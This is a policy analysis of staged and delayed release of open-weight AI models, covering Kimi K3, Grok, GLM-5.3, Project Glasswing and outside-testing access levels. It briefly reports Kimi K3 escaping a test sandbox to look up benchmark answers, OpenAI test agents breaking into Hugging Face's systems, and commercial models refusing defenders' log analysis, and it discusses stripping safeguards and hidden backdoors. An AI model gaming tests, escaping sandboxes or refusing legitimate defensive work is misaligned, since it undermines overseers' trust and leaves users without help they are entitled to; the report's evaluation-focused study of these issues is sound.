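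A developer that keeps the weights can see researchers' experiments and can withdraw the model before anyone else has repeated them. Meta gave reproducible research as one of its main reasons for sharing OPT. A developer could partly address these concerns by promising to keep the tested checkpoint available for a fixed period and to let researchers publish without its approval.

### A filter or a click

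Many developers now require people to fill out a form to get weights that are intended for almost everyone. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it received more than 150,000 download requests in about a week, or one every four seconds, compared with an average of fewer than 400 a week for OPT. Meta could hardly have checked the new applicants by hand, as it had the earlier ones.

Hugging Face lets a publisher review access requests individually or approve them automatically. With automatic approval, a person shares some contact details, accepts the terms and starts the download. The publisher gets evidence that users agreed to the licence and a list of users it could warn about a fault, but automatic approval doesn't screen out people who plan to break the licence.

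Both arrangements look like a request form from the outside, and a developer can truthfully describe either as gated access. A rater can tell them apart by applying. If a new account with no publications and no stated purpose gets the weights within minutes, the gate only records clicks. A developer that claims to do more should be able to say how many people applied, how many it refused and on what grounds. For OPT, Meta published the number of applications and approvals, but not the number of refusals. Even a low approval rate proves little if reviewers check only whether an email address seems respectable.

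### If the weights leak

Raters could judge containment by the precautions the developer took before any leak, including how many copies it sent out, how recipients had to store them, and whether it could trace each copy. This would be fairer than cancelling all credit for a preview when the weights leak, which would punish some developers for bad luck and give all of them a reason to keep quiet about leaks. LLaMA's restricted release would have scored poorly on its first day, since anyone with one approved person's link could download the model.

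Once the weights leak, the preview no longer limits who can get the model, so the developer shouldn't earn further credit for restricting access. It can still earn credit for its response, such as confirming the leak quickly and reassessing the risks as if it had published the weights itself. A leak also weakens the case for holding back an official release, because marginal risk is measured against what is already available, which now includes the leaked copy. Raters should be wary of a developer that shares weights carelessly and then cites the leak as a reason to publish.

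Credit for research is a separate matter, because a preview can leak and still produce useful findings. GPT-2's partners published some of theirs before the full release. The later previews offer less evidence of useful findings. Stanford researchers used their access to LLaMA to build a chatbot, Alpaca, which, according to the senators' letter, went offline soon after its release because of incorrect and troubling answers. This was a useful finding, but LLaMA had already leaked by then. For OPT, Meta's July 2022 update listed what applicants wanted to study, from protein design to bias in survey research, rather than what they had found. Meta said it would gather researchers' feedback before considering access beyond research, but it didn't say what feedback would persuade it to keep access limited to researchers.

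## If a model is hosted first and its weights come later, is that a safety measure?

Meta lost control of LLaMA because it sent the weights outside the company. In an API-first release, nobody outside the developer needs the weights before publication. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro this way in 2026 and published each model's weights within two weeks. A rater has to decide whether the wait was a precaution or just part of how the company launches products.

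### What hosting first can do

Hosting a model first can be a safety measure because the developer can respond to misuse while it still controls the weights. Outsiders can also test a hosted model, often without asking the developer, since anyone with an account can give it tasks. Their results may arrive in time to affect the decision to publish the weights. But outside testers usually have to leave the developer's safeguards in place and cannot retrain the model, so they may underestimate what people will do with the weights.

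Monitoring a hosted model is less informative if the developer has announced when it will publish the weights. Someone planning a serious attack has little reason to attempt it on a company's servers, where staff might notice, if they can run the same model privately in eleven days. If the developer detects little misuse during the hosted period, that is therefore better evidence about careless misuse than about planned misuse.

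### Kimi K3: eleven days in July

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI made K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, available through its apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. A copy of the post saved on launch day, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, already includes that date, so Moonshot chose it before seeing how the public would use the model.

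The post gives one reason for the gap, which is that Moonshot was working with "inference partners and open-source maintainers" (companies that run models for customers and volunteers who maintain the software for doing so) to make the rollout reliable. This required engineering work. K3's design makes it harder for a server to reuse earlier computation, so Moonshot wrote new code for vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models. It also recommended running K3 on at least 64 linked processors. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes what Moonshot released with the weights, including a technical report, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale.

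In its launch post, Moonshot gave no safety reason for the gap and named no finding that would stop it from publishing the weights. It did disclose that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, a fault it called "excessive proactiveness." It advised giving the model stricter instructions, but did not suggest that it would use the hosted period to study or fix the problem.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, has no safety section and mentions no outside safety test. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a footnote about a coding benchmark that includes some cybersecurity tasks. The footnote gives the number of refusals by rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI, presumably because refusals lowered those models' scores, but gives no number for K3. The technical report came out with the weights, so outsiders could not have used it to argue for a longer wait.

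The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI, both government institutes, tested K3 during the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compares it with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. On a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American closed models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

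Hosting K3 first gave government testers time to publish results four days before its weights were due. But the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. AISI planned to give K3 fuller tests once its weights were public, the same ones it had given GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institutes did not say whether Moonshot had cooperated.

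Their results could have supported either decision. K3 was far behind the best closed models, which suggests that publishing it would not raise the highest level of hacking ability available. But it was better than the best model people could already download, so publishing it would increase what anyone could do without a company monitoring them. Moonshot had not said which comparison it would use. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the company released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence.

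In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the incident as background to the next launch. If it had come to light in mid-July, Moonshot could have investigated it before publishing the weights, but by August people already had copies.

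### Kimi K3.1 Pro: twelve days in the autumn

Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. It opened hosted access on 23 October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, and it met that date too.

Moonshot's safety argument this time was for publishing the model, and it did not depend on hosting it first. Before the launch, the company removed security-related training data, which reduced the model's success at exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81% in an in-house test. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot considered the model weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least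 three months. Neither Maier nor the news reports mention a safety reason for waiting twelve days to publish the weights, or a result that would have led Moonshot to cancel their release.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had already tested the hosted version of K3.1 Pro. Maier was therefore too pessimistic in writing that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the firm's index of cyber ability, up from 41% for K3. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 57%.

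In Moonshot's own test the order was reversed, with V4.1-Flash scoring 85.7% and K3.1 Pro 81%. The tests measure different things, so both results could be right. But they lead to different conclusions about whether Moonshot was about to publish the most capable open-weight model for hacking. A careful developer would want to know that before publishing, and twelve days might have been enough to find out.

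An open-weight model can satisfy Moonshot's stated aim even if it is much better at hacking than anything available for download, as long as some closed model is better still, because the "absolute frontier" includes closed models. This aim is the nearest thing to a release gate in either launch. But Moonshot used an internal test to judge that K3.1 Pro satisfied it before the hosted period began, and did not make the decision to release the weights depend on anything it might learn from users or outside testers.

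### Commercial reasons for the gap

Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that within days of K3's launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company had stopped taking new subscriptions. This shortage does little to explain why Moonshot waited to publish the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company with few chips draw on other hosts' computing power. A company that is turning customers away would therefore seem to have a reason to publish sooner.

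Hosting revenue is a more natural explanation. Until the weights come out, everyone who wants the model has to use Moonshot's service. For K3, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $15 per million output tokens. For K3.1 Pro, it charged $2 and $10. After publication, other companies can offer the same model, though Chan points out that Moonshot can also keep selling access. A short period without competitors is clearly attractive, but Moonshot did not give it as a reason for K3's gap, so this explanation is a guess.

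The only explanation Moonshot gave for the delay was that it was preparing deployment partners. That fits the evidence for K3, but it fits K3.1 Pro less well. K3.1 Pro has the same size and basic design as K3, which outside companies had been able to run since July, so partners should have needed less time, yet the gap between hosting the model and releasing its weights was a day longer. Some preparation evidently took place, since TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for the model on its own chips. Still, two such similar gaps look more like a launch routine than a response to what Moonshot had learned about either model.

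### xAI waits until the model is old

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has waited much longer. It launched Grok-2 in August 2024 and published the weights in August 2025, after it had released both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk had described the policy at the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025: xAI would publish the previous version once the new one was mature and stable.

Unlike Moonshot, which set dates, xAI set a condition, but it depends on the quality of the new product and doesn't address whether the old one is dangerous. The condition makes commercial sense, because xAI gives away a model only when its paying customers have something better.

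The delay may have made publication safer anyway. By August 2025 people could already download stronger models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, so Grok-2 probably added little risk. Thinking Machines argues more generally that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. A rater could accept this and still give xAI no credit for learning from the delay. A year of hosting must have produced a lot of information about misuse, but when Musk announced the weights, he called Grok-2 the company's best model of the previous year and did not say what xAI had learned from running it.

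The version tested during hosting may also differ from the one published. When xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, some users had been talking to the Grok chatbot for about four months. But xAI had saved the published checkpoint before training the model for conversation. What the company had learned about the chatbot's behaviour, including what it refused to do, might not apply to the weights people downloaded.

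### A date or a gate

Moonshot's gaps were scheduled delays, so the weights would come out unless someone intervened. A release gate keeps the weights on the developer's servers until the model meets a stated condition. The difference matters most when evidence is late or ambiguous. AISI had not yet run its fuller test of K3 on 27 July, and Moonshot published the weights without it. A gate that required the test would have held them back until the results came in.

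Moonshot could have set a simple gate by promising to release K3's weights no earlier than 27 July, and only if outside testers found the model no better at developing exploits than the best model already available for download. K3 would have failed, since it scored 32% and the best downloadable model scored 24%. Moonshot could still have had a way to release the weights after failing. Under DeepSeek's rules of December 2026, a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model goes to a committee after further analysis. Moonshot might have persuaded such a committee that K3 was too far behind the closed models to matter much, but it would have had to make that case before publishing the weights.

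A schedule does help, because companies that plan to host a model and outside testers both need a date to work towards. AISI and CAISI knew when K3's weights were due and published before then. A promised date also doesn't prove that a developer would ignore bad news. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025 after saying it was on the way, and Moonshot may have had private criteria for postponing too. A rater can ask about such criteria, but should not give credit for ones that nobody outside the company has seen.

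### The Thinking Machines ladder

In July 2026 Thinking Machines proposed hosting a model first, then widening access when the evidence supports it rather than on a set schedule. The stages run from hosted access for a small group to open weights, and each has a purpose.

| Rung | What it is for | Did Inkling go through it before its weights came out? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Finding and repairing weaknesses early | Partly: four outside organisations had early access, to test the model |
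| Monitored access for the public | Seeing how people misuse the model while controls are still in place | Not mentioned |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Letting vetted defenders build tools such as attack detectors | Not mentioned; the company retrained the model itself to estimate the worst case |
| Access to internals for vetted researchers | Studying how safeguards fail | Not mentioned |
| Open weights | Letting anyone run, study and change the model | Published |

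(The answers about Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, come from its account of the release.)

The company's example of the first stage is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Its example of hosted fine-tuning comes from the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, who retrained a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. These examples show that individual stages can be useful, but not that a developer has taken one model through all of them.

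Inkling doesn't show that either. Thinking Machines went from testing to publishing the weights, and its account mentions no period of public hosting in between. This is consistent with the proposal, under which a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The company's tests had found no material increase in risk, so it had little reason to spend months on more restricted forms of release. But it published this reasoning after the release, and the post does not show that it had set the standard beforehand.

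Thinking Machines has not yet defined the conditions for moving from one release stage to the next. It has not set evidence standards or stop conditions, or decided how much uncertainty to tolerate or how to measure whether society is ready for the next stage. It says it will publish a fuller framework.

Readiness may be the hardest part to define. For cyberattacks, a developer could count how many widely used programs have fixed the flaws its model found. An equivalent measure is harder to find for biological weapons, where the defences include vaccines and laboratory controls that take years to build. Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. A developer in a hurry could meet that demand by giving each stage a set number of weeks, but its schedule would then be like Moonshot's.

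## Does delaying the weights reduce harm?

Moonshot held back K3's weights for 11 days, and OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for 264 days. A delay of any length only hinders people who have no other way to get the same ability. It doesn't affect attackers who can already download an equally good model, steal one, or rent one through someone else's account. If attackers do have to wait, the delay has some value because it postpones the harm, but it prevents the harm only if someone uses the time to find a reason not to publish or to repair the systems that attackers would target.

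### Who waits longer

Commey turns this argument into equations about three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the resources to look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect systems, often with little money.

Commey assumes that while a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a constant rate of λ_D. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate. The illustrative values of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months.

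Attackers may get a model sooner than defenders because they have more routes to one, and the rates for separate routes add up. Suppose anyone can wait for a rival developer to publish an equally good model, at a rate of 0.70, and attackers can also steal one, at a rate of 0.25. The attackers' total rate is then 0.95, while law-abiding defenders stay at 0.70.

Restricting the weights delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers obtain substitutes at a faster rate (λ_S > λ_D). With Commey's values, after a year of restriction the attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

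With other rates, attackers gain more from publication than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, where λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to the attacker's ability as to the defender's. This could happen if defenders can buy access to a good hosted model and its provider effectively bans attackers.

Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. The case for delay is therefore strongest for a model that would make amateurs dangerous, and much weaker for one likely to be misused by foreign intelligence services.

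### The odds for a defender-first window

A defender-first window makes the selected defenders no safer until they have used the model to find flaws, written repairs and installed them. Commey assumes that they finish at a rate of μ per year. The window succeeds if they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. For a window of τ years, the chance of success is

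μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The formula describes a race between defenders and attackers with a time limit. Defenders finish at rate μ and attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ_S, so the first of these events happens at the combined rate, μ + λ_S. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of these events happens before the window closes. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish first, which equals their share of the combined rate.

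The table applies the formula to windows of different lengths. The first column of results uses Commey's baseline, in which defenders need almost five months on average and attackers need about a year. The middle column keeps the baseline for defenders, but attackers get a substitute after five months on average. The last column uses Commey's example of a nearly empty window, in which defenders need two years and attackers need three months.

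| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95 | μ = 2.5, λ_S = 2.4 | μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3's gap) | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| 14 days | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| 90 days | 42% | 36% | 7% |
| 264 days (GPT-2's gap) | 66% | 50% | 11% |
| One year | 70% | 51% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 51% | 11% |

Neither Moonshot nor OpenAI used its gap to help selected defenders install protection, so the 7% and 66% apply to hypothetical windows of the same length. In a window of a week or two, success depends almost entirely on how fast defenders work, because attackers are unlikely to find a substitute in that time. For an eleven-day window to have an even chance of success, defenders would have to finish in about fifteen days on average.

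Extending an already long window helps little. Lengthening the baseline window from 264 days to a year adds only four percentage points, and in the last column even a permanent restriction would fail eight times out of nine. A rater who gave more credit for each extra month of delay would be rewarding time that is likely to add little protection.

The formula also treats defence as a single job that is either finished or not. It leaves out the chance that a repair fails or that a selected defender leaks the model, so the true odds could be worse.

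### Four policies compared

Commey also compares four release policies by their overall effect on society. The first keeps the model under controlled access permanently. The second gives defenders access for a period before publishing the weights. The other two publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with very few. Each policy's score is the benefit of access minus the harm from misuse, with later years counting for less. Policies that release weights also get a one-time deduction because nobody can recall published weights.

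Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities. They depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so a company that quoted the 43.6% as evidence for publishing could mislead readers.

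The results depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, a tiny lead compared with the median winning margin of 0.227.

The comparison is more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access does better in 2.5% of the combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers has a smaller effect, with controlled access doing better in 25.3% of combinations when they are slowest and 12.9% when they are fastest. In these calculations, how much harm amateurs would do matters more than what China or a criminal gang could obtain anyway, although debates about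 withholding tend to concentrate on the latter.

Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them. The equations also treat each group's search for a substitute as independent, which rules out events that affect everyone at once. Yet by 2026 developers were publishing comparable open-weight models every month or two, and attackers and defenders can download each one on the same day.

### How soon does a substitute appear?

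The best available evidence on substitutes is the lag between open-weight and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model from the previous November. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence because it had only a few.

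Other estimates of the lag between open and closed models range from three to seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*. It put the lag in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 it estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking alone. The gap in one field can differ from the overall gap, and it can widen suddenly when a closed model makes a large advance. AISI saw such advances in April 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its July figure did not predict how quickly open models would match them.

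No open-weight model available in June 2026 was an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap, which was premature.

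AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. That is reasonable if the withheld model is one of those closed models. But a developer deciding whether to publish open weights needs to know how soon another downloadable model will match its own, which the lag does not measure.

Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, and a second open-weight developer is three weeks behind the first. If the first developer withholds its weights for six months, attackers wait only three weeks for a substitute, regardless of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

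K3 was the strongest downloadable model for hacking when Moonshot published its weights in late July 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model yet. If Moonshot had withheld K3 until the end of the year, attackers would still have had a better model within weeks, unless Z.ai had also delayed GLM-5.3.

Two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Few amateurs have the 64 linked processors that Moonshot recommends for K3. But open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could afford about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These estimates use advertised prices, and running downloaded weights may cost more or less.

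### What defenders did with Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It chose about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, hoping to give defenders what it called "a durable advantage". Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights, so their head start would last until someone else released a similar model.

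The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity between them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Partners like Mozilla could fix and ship their own code without waiting for others.

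Flaws in open-source software were harder to fix, because Anthropic had to report each one to maintainers, many of them volunteers. It scanned more than 1,000 projects and by late May had reported about 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out those not yet patched.

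Schneier on Security complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to understand why. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic also expected many more patches within its 90-day disclosure deadline.

Few had appeared by November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 2 November:

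| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

(Anthropic reported some flaws without review when maintainers asked for them, so the stages are not a strict sequence.)

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by an analyst at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 15 new fixes in Anthropic's records between early September and early November, while the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. The analyst called the result a "staggering failure".

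That verdict is too harsh, because the records omit many repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, or about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws. Anthropic had reported many of those flaws only recently, and the totals exclude what partners fixed in their own products. Even so, most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software were apparently still unfixed seven months after the project began.

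The head start was over by September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports one comparison in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their conclusion also means that Anthropic's own advantage lasted only about five months.

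Other people were also finding the same flaws. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay private for months, which Anthropic no longer believes. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit without disclosure.

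A patch protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. It produced one-click attacks for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A rater judging a defender-first window should therefore ask how many users received the fixes. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of protection, and a large number left unfixed may even be a bad sign.

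Glasswing seems to have given a real head start to organisations that could fix their own software. Open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, and a longer window would have helped them only slowly. Anthropic also says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human review remained the bottleneck. The new service sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up, which moves some of the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not real vulnerabilities.

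Nobody has shown whether Glasswing prevented attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Defenders may have used their time well, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. Attackers may also have used the model without anyone identifying it.

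### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave vetted security partners a preview of GLM-5.3 and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Two weeks is very little time to protect software. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Glasswing, so a partner who reported a flaw on the first day could expect a patch at about the time the weights came out. Users would still have had to install it. With Commey's baseline rates, a two-week window has a 9% chance of success.

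Two weeks could have been long enough to test the model, and testing appears to have been the main purpose of the delay. A rater should therefore look at what the partners found and whether Z.ai could still have acted on it. The testing can deserve credit even if nobody patched anything.

### Weak tests and excluded defenders

A delay can also compensate for poor testing, because a limited release may reveal a dangerous ability that weak tests missed. If the developer has already tested the model thoroughly, including with adversarial fine-tuning, it will probably learn little from a limited release, especially when the model is only slightly better than those people already have. By this argument, staged release matters most at the companies whose assessments are least reliable.

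The argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because problems have to be found before publication. But a company that tests badly may also be bad at noticing problems during a limited release. Outside testers can help with that, so the same delay is more valuable with outside testing than without it.

However, every restriction also shuts out defenders the developer did not select. Z.ai argued this when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, whom closed-model companies might leave out. Anthropic has since widened its own programme. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with another scheme for security professionals and created three levels of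 access.

Restricted access to models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems, its staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. Commey recounts that the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

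This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having capable open weights, but it is weaker evidence against a short delay. GLM-5.2 was already available when Hugging Face needed it, and a few more weeks of testing before its release would have affected Hugging Face's response only if the break-in had happened during those weeks. Longer restrictions do more harm to the defenders they exclude, so the objection is much stronger against keeping a model closed for years than against holding its weights for a month while outsiders test it.

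## What can outsiders find out before the weights are public?

Holding weights back for a month of outside testing makes sense only if the testers can learn what people will do with the weights. They can learn little about this through a chat interface, because it keeps the safeguards that people can remove once they have the weights. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

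Removing safeguards can change a test result completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b questions about creating biological threats. With its safeguards, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human experts. But the original model never refused the hacking tests, and further training barely raised its scores on them. Someone who tested only the original would have judged its hacking ability about right but could not have known how well it could answer the biology questions.

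### From a chat window to the weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers train the model on their own data. With white-box access, testers can see and change everything inside the model.

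Black-box access covers several arrangements that differ greatly for an open-weight model, so the table splits it into its first three rows.

| What testers get | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered interface that ordinary users see | How often the model refuses, and whether known tricks get past its safeguards | What it can do without them |
| The same model with the screening programs off | How much protection comes from the model itself | What it would answer if it stopped refusing |
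| A helpful-only version | What the model can already do for someone who has removed its refusals | How much more dangerous further training could make it |
| Fine-tuning on the testers' own data | Whether specialised training raises a dangerous ability, and at what cost | Whether the model has hidden behaviour that their tests never trigger |
| The full weights, or equivalent access to internals | How safeguards fail inside the model, and whether it is concealing an ability | What methods people will invent later |

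A developer could truthfully report "black-box access before release" for any of the first three rows, although the first reveals little about the published weights. A helpful-only version is much more informative and fairly easy to provide. Wallace and colleagues cut refusals to nearly zero with one extra stage of training, and the model kept its general abilities.

Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can modify, but Casper and colleagues warn that computing costs make it hard to run on many models. An outside group might have enough money to remove a model's refusals but not to copy what a well-funded attacker would do next.

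White-box access helps evaluators find problems that are hard to detect by asking the model questions. For example, a model might have a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, and nobody can try every input. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

Developers usually object to deep access because testers could work out a model's design or leak what they learn. This objection is weaker when a developer is about to publish the weights, since anyone will soon be able to study the design. The developer still has to protect its training data and methods, and a leak would take away its option not to publish. It could reduce the risk of a leak by having testers work through an API or at its offices.

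### Time and information

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They expect testers with one to three weeks to find mainly obvious weaknesses, because that rarely leaves time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days, and Z.ai spent two weeks with its security partners. By this standard, neither period was long enough for a thorough test.

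Longer testing has a cost besides the delay, since it gives the developer more time to change the model after outsiders have studied it.

Testers also need information that they can't get from the model, such as what was in its training data and how the developer ran its own tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The comparison gave outsiders reason to doubt that filtering had made the model safer, which they might have assumed if they had known only that OpenAI filtered the data.

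Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine depth of access, information and time. The lowest offers black-box access, including to a helpful-only version, for at least 20 business days, and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds fine-tuning and more information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The highest adds white-box access and still more information, lasts more than 20 business days, and might suit cases where the release decision depends on the results. Publishing a powerful model's weights seems to fit the highest level, because the developer can't reverse the decision if the test missed something.

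### gpt-oss: reviewing someone else's experiment

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again. He said the company needed time for more safety tests (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*) and gave no new date (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the model in August.

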